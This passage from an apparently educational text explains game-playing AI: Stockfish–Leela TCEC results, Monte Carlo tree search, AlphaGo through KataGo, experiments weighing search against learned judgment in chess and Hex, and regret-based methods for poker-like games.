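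They have met regularly in the 100-game final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). The scores below come from the Leela Chess Zero project's records and, for Season 28, from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Year | Stockfish–Leela | Leela's GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2020 | 47.5–52.5 | 4 × RTX 2080 Ti |
| 18 | 2020 | 53.5–46.5 | 4 × V100 |
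| 19 | 2020 | 54.5–45.5 | 4 × V100 |
| 21 | 2021 | 56–44 | 4 × V100 |
| 23 | 2022 | 58.5–41.5 | 2 × A100 |
| 24 | 2023 | 52–48 | 2 × A100 |
| 25 | 2023 | 52–48 | 2 × A100 |
| 26 | 2024 | 57–43 | 2 × A100 |
| 28 | 2025 | 57.5–42.5 | 8 × RTX 5090 |

Stockfish has won every final against Leela since Season 17, but some of the scores were close. A 52–48 score corresponds to a lead of 14 Elo points with a margin of error of 49, so it does not establish which engine was stronger. In Season 28, Leela ran out of time in a drawn position and lost, probably because of a bug, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). A draw would have changed the final score only to 57–43.

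The Season 19 final was the first after Stockfish adopted NNUE. If the gain of about 90 Elo had carried over in full, Stockfish should have scored about 66%, but it scored 54.5%, one point more than in the previous final. Leela had improved in the meantime, and the strongest engines draw more often when they have more time. Draws rose from 45% to 61% between the two NNUE tests as the time and number of threads increased. An engine's gain over its own earlier version does not reliably predict its gain against a different kind of opponent.

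It is hard to settle whether the hardware is fair to both engines. The chess programmer Ed Schröder, posting as Rebel (2026) in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, asked whether 512 CPU threads gave Stockfish an advantage over Leela, which had eight GPUs. Another member answered that those GPUs contain 174,080 cores, but Schröder pointed out that a GPU core does far less than a CPU core. A third contributor compared rated power, which is 720 watts for the CPUs and 4,600 watts for the GPUs. By that measure Leela has the larger machine, though rated power does not measure how much useful work each machine does.

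The matches don't cleanly compare hand-built and self-taught chess either. The Stockfish team trained its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and for version 19 it had a strong Leela network score hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish therefore uses knowledge from Leela's large, slow network in a form that an ordinary processor can apply millions of times a second.

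Leela missed the Season 29 final in 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* lists the qualifying scores as 35 points for Stockfish, 34 for the newcomer Reckless and 31 for Leela. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59–41. Leela may still have been the harder opponent for Stockfish. It scored half the points in their games in the qualifying division, according to the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), though they played only eight. It had also scored more than 41 in each of its six previous finals. Reckless qualified largely by beating the weaker engines, winning all four of its game pairs against Obsidian and three of four against Berserk.

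## Self-play and tree search in Go, from AlphaGo to KataGo

Alpha-beta search took chess programs past the world champion but did little for Go, which has many more moves to search and no simple way to evaluate a position. Even with ideal move ordering, a program that looks four moves ahead for each side must examine about 7.8 billion leaves in Go, compared with about 3 million in chess. The positions it reaches are still hard to evaluate, because it may take dozens more moves to become clear which groups of stones will survive.

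### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree one line at a time and favours moves that look good or that the program has explored little. Early versions judged positions with rollouts, in which the program quickly plays the game to the end with random or nearly random moves for both sides. A finished game of Go is easy to score, so the program needs no evaluation function. If Black wins 60 of 100 rollouts, the position is worth (60 − 40) / 100 = +0.2 to Black.

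Rollouts alone are misleading when a move has a single strong reply, because random players usually miss it. In the nine-leaf minimax example, random replies would make move C look worth 4, although a good opponent would hold it to 1. MCTS corrects this by keeping the results in a tree. As results accumulate, the program sends more of its simulations to the opponent's best reply, and the average for C falls towards 1. With unlimited simulations, MCTS converges on perfect play.

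Each simulation has four steps.

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, each time choosing the one with the highest score under a formula, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new position to the tree, and a policy assigns a probability to each legal move there.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the value of the new position with a rollout, a value function or both.
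4. Backup: it goes back up the same line, adds one visit to every move on it and includes the new estimate in each move's average. A good result for one player counts as a bad one for the other.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average would be riskier, because a few lucky results can inflate the average of a move with few visits.

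AlphaGo and its successors select moves with a formula called PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bound for trees). The score of a move a is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, P(a) is the probability that the policy gives it, N(a) is its number of visits, and the total covers all the moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. AlphaGo used 5 and KataGo, a later program, uses 1.1. In the example below, c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations, so the square root is 10.

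| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus for exploration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 10 / 80 = 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.30 × 10 / 20 = 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.10 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.133 |

The program explores B next, even though A has the better average. Suppose the simulation returns a poor result of −0.55. B now has 20 visits and an average of 0.02, so its score drops to about 0.164. A's score barely changes, so the program explores A next. It occasionally visits C as C's bonus grows, but it won't do so often unless C's results improve.

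With Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and rollouts, Go programs caught up with strong amateurs and beat some top professionals, but only when given a four-stone handicap. In 2014 Coulom guessed that a win without a handicap might take another ten years, but according to SMARTmania it took about a year and a half.

### The parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo kept MCTS and added neural networks to choose and evaluate moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained the networks in stages.

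AlphaGo's first network was a policy network that learned to predict human moves. It trained on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on the KGS Go server. In games it had not seen, it picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best previous programs. DeepMind also trained a much simpler rollout policy, which picked the human's move only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. At that speed, one processor thread could play about 1,000 complete games per second.

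The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of examples of correct answers. A copy of the policy network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

The last network was a value network, which estimated the winner from the position alone. When first trained on human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions from its training data and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million games by self-play and took a single position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

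During a game, AlphaGo used the policy network for P in the PUCT formula. It evaluated each new position with both the value network and one rollout, then averaged the two results. This version won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of them. The rollouts came from a weak player but reached the end of the game, while the value network estimated how games between stronger players would end. The network that imitated humans supplied better values of P than the one trained further by reinforcement learning, even though the latter was the stronger player. The team attributed this to people choosing among a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move and gives the search fewer alternatives to examine.

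### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won all five formal games. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played with less time. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, but it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

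Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, studied those games and predicted that he would win easily. In the five months between those games and his match against AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016, DeepMind made the networks larger and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo played with search, instead of games by the policy network alone. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, meaning a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone. Go teachers recommend shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. One commentator thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. The policy network gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human player would choose it. The move therefore started with a tiny exploration bonus, but simulations of it returned high enough values to make it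 the most visited. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the project, calls the move creative and credits it with winning the game. Whether it decided the game is uncertain, but AlphaGo clearly did not copy it from its human examples.

Lee won the fourth game after an unlikely move of his own. Playing White and apparently losing, he thought for half an hour, then wedged a stone between Black's in the centre at move 78. AlphaGo had again put the chance of a human playing there at one in 10,000. With equal visit counts, a move with a probability of 0.3 gets an exploration bonus 3,000 times larger, so the search had probably spent little time on Lee's move before AlphaGo replied with a mistake.

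The low probability explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move, but not everything that followed. Once Lee had played the stone, every later simulation started from a position that contained it. Yet according to a post by Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. The value network's evaluation of the position must have been wrong as well.

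A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals around the start of 2017, which was stronger evidence of skill than a five-game match could provide. That May, it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without any human games. A single network took the last eight positions as input and produced both the move probabilities p and the value v, and the program used no rollouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains that the program could teach itself because a search usually selects much stronger moves than the network guiding it would choose alone. Training repeated the following cycle.

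1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games consist of random moves.
2. In every position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and converts the visits into search probabilities, π. In the worked example, 79, 19 and 2 visits become 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02.
3. The program chooses its move from these probabilities. For the first 30 moves it picks in proportion to the visits, for variety, and after that it plays the most visited move.
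4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The program stores each position with its search probabilities and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, and v closer to z.
6. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best, it takes over the self-play.

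A better network guides the next search to better moves, which become the network's new training targets. The program mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that every move has some chance of being searched.

The training minimises a loss function, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first part is the squared error of the value. If the network predicts 0.1 and the player loses, this part is (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21. The second part compares the network's move probabilities with the search's, summed over all moves. In the worked example, the network gave the three moves 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which contributes 0.68. If the network matched the search exactly, this would fall to 0.58, the lowest possible value. The last part penalises large weights (θ stands for all the weights), which discourages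 memorising. Its constant c is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the c in PUCT.

The network learns to imitate searches that it guided itself, so an error shared by the network and the search could in principle persist. The results of finished games provide a check because they are determined by the rules, not by the network's estimates. In its experiments, the team saw steady improvement throughout training, without the reversals that earlier researchers had warned about, but this does not guarantee that reversals cannot happen.

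In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100–0. It ran on four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48. In a second run, a network twice as deep trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, this version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858, a gap that corresponds to about 87 wins in 100 for AlphaGo Zero.

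The 100–0 score came partly from better network design, not only from learning without human data. Among networks trained on the same self-play games, a newer design with shortcuts between layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. A fairer test of learning without human data compared the self-taught program with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, with 54% correct against 49%, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. The comparison with Master, which used the new learning method but started from human games, is less clean because Master also kept the old rollouts and hand-made inputs.

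After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, like a beginner. After 19 hours, it played with some grasp of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then replaced some with its own variations. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, which are chases across the board that human beginners study early. The first AlphaGo did not need to learn them because its programmers had included the outcome of ladders in its inputs.

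### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero applied almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the changes. AlphaZero's network estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess has draws. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples, but AlphaZero did not, because chess pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero also always used the newest network for self-play, whereas AlphaGo Zero had required a new network to win 55% of games against the current best before replacing it. The settings were the same for every game, apart from the amount of exploration noise, but each game needed its own separately trained network.

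| Game | Opponent in a 100-game match | Wins | Draws | Losses | Training time to overtake a reference program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | none | 40 | 8 hours (the version that beat Lee) |

The short training times depended on 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The chess result corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points over a version of Stockfish that still had a hand-written evaluation. Some of that lead may have come from the match conditions rather than the method, since AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, while Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte for its transposition table. In Go, AlphaZero did not play the stronger AlphaGo Zero from the 40-day run. The most important result was that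 one procedure reached this level in three games without hand-written knowledge of how to play them well.

AlphaZero still used the exact rules during search to work out the position each move would produce. MuZero, which could master games without being given their rules, followed three years later, according to SMARTmania. It replaces the rules in the search with three learned functions. The first turns the program's observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third estimates the policy and value from a hidden state. With these functions, MCTS can look several moves ahead without running the real game.

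Training compares MuZero's predictions with the rewards and results that followed, and with the probabilities from its searches. The hidden state needs to contain only what helps with these predictions, not a description of the whole board. This made the method suitable for Atari video games as well as board games, since nobody has to write down how the screen changes after each action. Outside the search, the real game still determines which moves are legal in the current position, what happens after the chosen move, and who wins.

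### How KataGo reduced the cost

Few researchers could afford training on this scale. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which repeated AlphaZero's approach in Go, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo also started from random play and used no human games.

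KataGo saved some computation by varying the length of its searches. The network's value and policy need different kinds of data. Each game gives the value only one result to learn from, so it learns best from a large number of quick games. The policy needs long searches, because short ones rarely improve on what the network already suggests. KataGo therefore searched 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the turns with the longer search. (It later raised these limits to 1,000 and 200.) The average turn used 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 positions, so the same amount of computation produced about 2.7 times as many games as full searches on every turn would have, while still producing two-thirds as many examples for the policy.

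Another change concerned exploration. AlphaGo Zero's random noise makes the search try unlikely moves, but a good one may look bad at first and get no second visit. KataGo forces a minimum number of visits on each such move once the search has tried it:

forced visits = √(2 × P × total visits)

A move with a probability of 1% gets at least three or four visits out of 600. Most of these moves are bad, and AlphaZero's method would have taught the network to play them slightly more often, so KataGo removes the extra visits before training unless the move turned out to be good.

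Wu also gave the network more to learn from each game. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. KataGo's network also predicts the final score, the opponent's next move, and who will own each point of the board, so the error shows up at the corner itself. Special layers combine information from the whole board, because a fight in one corner can depend on threats far away. Training began with a small, fast network and moved to larger ones as they caught up.

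Wu removed these techniques one at a time in shorter runs and found that each technique sped up learning. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) provides some outside support. It describes Go-Exploit, another variant of AlphaZero, which learned more from the same amount of data after its developers added KataGo's mixed search lengths and its forced visits with pruning. They called the evidence suggestive but not definitive. Predicting the owner of each point is specific to Go and has no direct equivalent in chess. People can now run KataGo on a phone.

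### What the programs were still given

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning without human knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to play Go well. Each program still started with a lot of information about the game.

| Program | Human games | How the search finds the next position | Other knowledge of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | yes | exact rules | hand-made inputs, such as ladders, and patterns for rollouts |
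| AlphaGo Zero | no | exact rules | grid-shaped input, rotations and reflections |
| AlphaZero | no | exact rules | board-shaped input for each game |
| MuZero | no | learned model | legal moves in the current position |
| KataGo | no | exact rules | some hand-made inputs, ownership and score targets |

These programs also needed far more practice than any person gets. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in the shorter of its two training runs, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day.

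The programs also needed a clear result at the end of each game. People stop playing when both sides agree on which territory each owns, and the usual human scoring rules are not well defined if a game ends before the borders are settled. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and often ended games that way in its first hours, so DeepMind trained it with the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a definite score to any final position.

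## How much playing strength comes from search and how much from learned judgment

AlphaGo Zero and its successors choose moves with a search guided by a neural network. To measure what the search contributes, researchers keep the trained network fixed and vary only how many positions the program examines before each move. At one extreme, called policy-only play, the program runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability.

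### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues tested the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero with and without search. It was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 when the network chose moves alone. By the Elo formula, a 2,130-point gap means the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. No match between the two could measure such a gap directly, so the figure depends on results against programs of intermediate strength.

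The network alone was still a strong player. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. The newer network would score about 37 points in 100 games against that version without looking ahead.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured how strength in chess grows with the amount of search. Braun trained a small AlphaZero-style program from random play in 2.5 days, on eight GPUs that cost $43 to rent. The program then played Stockfish 13, which could examine only a fixed number of positions per move.

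| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| none (policy-only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches produced half of the total gain of 1,593 points. The last tenfold increase added only 137, but each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the true gain could be well above or below that. At the higher search counts, the program also ran up to 16 searches at once, which saves time but weakens play somewhat because each search starts without the results of the others. The loss was about 235 points at 100 searches per move but only 45 at 1,000, so it probably explains little of the smaller gain at 100,000.

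Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so the fact that 1,658 is about half of 3,251 does not mean that judgment supplies half of the program's strength. The gain of 1,593 points comes from the search and this network together, since the network evaluates every new position that the search reaches.

Braun's tests with smaller networks show how closely search and learned judgment depend on each other. A network with about one-thirteenth as many adjustable numbers reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, roughly what the full network achieved with 1,000. Better judgment therefore added about as much strength as a hundredfold increase in search, although each search takes less computation with the small network. In another test, a small network fell further behind the larger one it had learned from when both searched more, trailing by 176 points at 25 searches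 per move and by 258 points at 250.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without searching. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It cannot rely on memorised positions, because almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before.

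The team compared the transformer with several other players in a tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value function only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
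| Leela Chess Zero, value function only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The AlphaZero and Leela results isolate the effect of search because the network stays the same. Compared with policy-only play, 400 simulations added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. Using only the value function to try each legal move and pick the best resulting position is a search one move deep. That accounts for 215 of AlphaZero's added points and 126 of Leela's, so most of the gain came from searching more than one move deep.

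The transformer's result doesn't isolate the effect of search in the same way, because the transformer was trained differently from the other programs. It finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. Larger transformers did better than smaller ones, but Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether even larger ones would close the gap.

Against people in fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached 2,895, almost 600 points more than its rating of 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

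- People usually resign lost positions, while programs play on. The transformer sometimes failed to finish won games, because it rated several moves at nearly 100%, had no record of its earlier choices and could switch back and forth between plans.
- People and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.
- The transformer made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do.

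The first and third reasons concern weaknesses that search could correct, but the second is only a measurement problem. The team did not work out how much each contributed.

Ruoss and colleagues describe the result against people as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run higher than in-person tournament ratings and nobody has tested these networks in long games. The transformer had some help from search. When its five best moves all had estimated chances of winning above 99%, the program checked with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, played Stockfish's choice among them. This helped the transformer finish games it was already winning, but does not explain how it got into winning positions.

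### Trading training for search

If extra training and extra search both make a program stronger, a developer can use more of one and less of the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved copies throughout training. On the 9 × 9 board, these copies played with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15 for the same playing strength.

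Suppose a program needs to search 450 positions per move to reach a certain rating. With ten times the training, it needs 450 / 15 = 30 positions, and with a hundred times the training it needs 30 / 15 = 2, which leaves almost no search to save. More generally, multiplying the training by k divides the search by about k^1.18, because 10^1.18 is about 15. Doubling the training cuts the search by a factor of about 2.3.

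This exchange rate compares proportional changes, but training takes far more computation in total than choosing a move. Jones found that a network needing about 500,000 operations per position was large enough for perfect play on the 9 × 9 board. If such a network searches 30 positions instead of 450, it saves 210 million operations per move. Increasing its training from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, the most that Jones used on this board, takes an extra 9 × 10¹⁶. The program would have to play about 430 million moves, or more than ten million games, to save that many operations. Extra training can therefore reduce total computation for a program that millions of people use, but not for one that plays a single match.

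Jones had expected that multiplying the compute used for search would improve play much more than multiplying training compute by the same factor. The suggested reason that search needs less compute in total is that it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

The figure of 15 may not apply to larger games. On a 9 × 9 Hex board, a small network can learn to play perfectly, which no program can do in chess or Go. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similarly regular gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five marbles on a board with rotating sections. This supports Jones's results on training, but it does not show that training can substitute for search at the same rate.

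### Search in the training data

These experiments measure what search adds during a game, but networks that play without search still benefit from the searches used to train them. AlphaGo Zero's policy learned to imitate its own searches, and the transformer learned from Stockfish estimates that would have taken a single copy of the engine 8,864 days to compute.

Training a network to imitate a search differs somewhat from training it to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues point out that Leela's network learned from games played with search, and that a network playing alone reaches different positions. They further trained a released Leela network on games against itself, with no search at any stage. The training rewarded good results and penalised the network for abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly.

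After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. It won 361 games against the original, lost 321 and drew 318. This gain may be partly luck, because the team tried many settings and reported the best. Its small size could mean that the network had already learned from imitation most of what it could do in one pass, or that the extra training was too short.

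### Look-ahead inside the network

A network might also learn to look ahead to some extent within a single pass. Miłosz and colleagues cite two studies of networks from the Leela project. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence that such a network represents good later moves as well as the move it is about to play. Sandmann and colleagues (2025) found that in puzzles with a single winning move, the network's middle layers often identified this move, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. The researchers could reverse most of these errors by altering the network's internal values.

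Neither finding means that the network runs a tree search. One pass through the network uses a fixed number of layers, so it cannot take longer on a difficult position, as a search can. But Ruoss and colleagues found that adding layers helped even when the total parameter count stayed the same. Their networks solved 55% of puzzles with two layers and 81% with 16, although four layers did worse than two and 32 brought no further gain. The overall improvement is consistent with the layers carrying out successive steps of a calculation, but deeper networks can also do better for other reasons.

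Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, deliberately trained a network to look ahead. Their program, DiffuSearch, adapts a method from image generators, which refine noise step by step. DiffuSearch starts with the current position followed by blanks. Over 20 steps, it fills in its next move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply and so on, up to four half-moves. It then plays the first move.

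With 10,000 games of training data, DiffuSearch reached a rating of 1,728, while an ordinary network that ran 100 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search reached 1,186. DiffuSearch chose the same move as Stockfish 41% of the time, compared with 22% for a network that predicted only the next move. When the team trained it on random future moves with the correct resulting positions, it still matched Stockfish's move 39% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how moves change the board, not from seeing strong future moves.

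DiffuSearch's advantage over MCTS is less impressive because the search relied on a weak value function. Used alone, this function had a rating of 1,028, below the policy's 1,075. In a second test with 100,000 games of training data, adding search raised the policy's rating only from 1,467 to 1,469, whereas it had added hundreds of points for AlphaZero and Leela. DiffuSearch reached 1,995 in that test, far below Stockfish's 2,689. The learned forecast beat a search that relied on poor judgment, so the results don't show that it can replace search with good judgment.

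### Positions where search still decides

The best argument for learned judgment is that a good network can play master-level fast chess without tree search, while search with a poor value function adds little. But search improved every well-trained self-play network in these experiments, by 566 to 2,130 points over policy-only play. Search matters most in positions where the right move depends on an exact sequence of replies.

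Forced checkmates are the clearest case. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Leela network, without search, on positions where the player to move can force mate. The network had to choose a correct move at every turn.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, and their first moves are also harder to find. The network solves about 77% of mates in four and 58% of mates in five. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after the correct first move, so if the two sets of positions are comparable, the network finds that first move in about 58 / 77, or 75%, of cases. A search can follow the moves to checkmate and confirm the result from the rules, but the network has to estimate it.

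Even a short search can help. In 71% of the network's failures on puzzles, the correct move was its second choice, so a search that compared only the top two moves would at least include it. In the 2024 comparison, Leela's policy alone failed on 11.4% of the puzzles, but the program failed on only 0.4% with 400 simulations.

But solving puzzles is only part of playing well. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, it solved 96.8% of their largest set, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points.

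Search also helps in less forcing positions. Braun found that it improved the choice of move most when the outcome was still open and a few moves were serious candidates. It helped little when one side was already winning or when the search spread its visits over many moves. This suggests searching contested positions longer, but when Braun tried this during training, the program became about 60 to 100 points weaker. Many of the other positions received only shallow searches, which gave the network little new to learn from.

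## Hidden information: poker, Stratego and real-time strategy games

Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search assume that a program can estimate the value of a position from the position alone. When players hide cards or pieces from each other, the value also depends on how the players choose their moves, so programs need other methods of learning and search.

### Why a hidden card changes the value of a position

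A three-card poker game shows the problem. Ann receives an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Ben always receives the king. Both know this, but Ben cannot see which card Ann has. Each puts one chip in the pot. Ann can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet another chip. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his first chip, or call by adding a second chip, in which case the higher card wins.

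Ann should always bet with the ace, because betting wins at least as much as checking. With the queen she loses a chip if she checks, so she may prefer to bluff. Suppose she has just bet.

| How often Ann bluffs with the queen | Chance that her bet is a bluff | Ben's average result if he calls | If he folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| one time in three | 1/4 | −1 | −1 |
| always | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

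Ben sees the same king and the same pot in every row, yet the value of calling ranges from −2 to 0. No value function could give the right number from the king and the pot alone. Even if Ann holds the ace this time, Ben's best choice depends on what she would have done with the queen. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence on what players would have done in other circumstances as the main difficulty of such games.

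The example also shows why good players randomise. If Ann never bluffs, Ben can fold to every bet, and she breaks even on average. If she always bluffs, he can call every bet, and she still breaks even. If she bluffs one time in three, she wins an average of a third of a chip per hand whatever Ben does. Ben's equilibrium strategy is to call two bets in three. If he called less often, Ann could profit by always bluffing, and if he called more often, she could stop bluffing and win more with her aces.

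### Regret matching

Regret matching is a simple way for a program to learn such strategies. After each round, the program calculates its regret for each action, which is what that action would have earned minus what the program actually earned. It keeps a running total of regret for every action and chooses its next action with probability proportional to the positive totals.

Suppose a program plays rock in its first game of rock-paper-scissors and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored 0, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have scored 1, so its regret is 2. In the second round the program happens to pick scissors and loses to rock.

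| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probabilities for round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probabilities for round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

When two copies of the program play each other, their probabilities can keep swinging as each reacts to the other, but each copy's average strategy over all rounds approaches one third for each action. More generally, in every two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret falls towards zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

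### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker involves many decisions in a row, so it needs more than one table of regrets. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007. It keeps a separate table for every information set, which is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Ann has one information set for each card, and Ben has one for facing a bet.

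CFR weights each result by the probability that chance and the opponent would produce the position, leaving out the player's own earlier choices. This is why the regret is called "counterfactual". A decision that the player currently avoids can still accumulate regret, so the program keeps learning about it.

Suppose Ann and Ben start by choosing every action half the time. With the queen, a bluff earns Ann ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5 on average, and a check earns −1. She holds the queen in half of all deals, so the weighted values are −0.25 and −0.5. Her even mix of the two is worth −0.375, so her regret is +0.125 for bluffing and −0.125 for checking. Only bluffing has a positive total regret, so she always bluffs in the second round. By the same calculation, Ben always calls.

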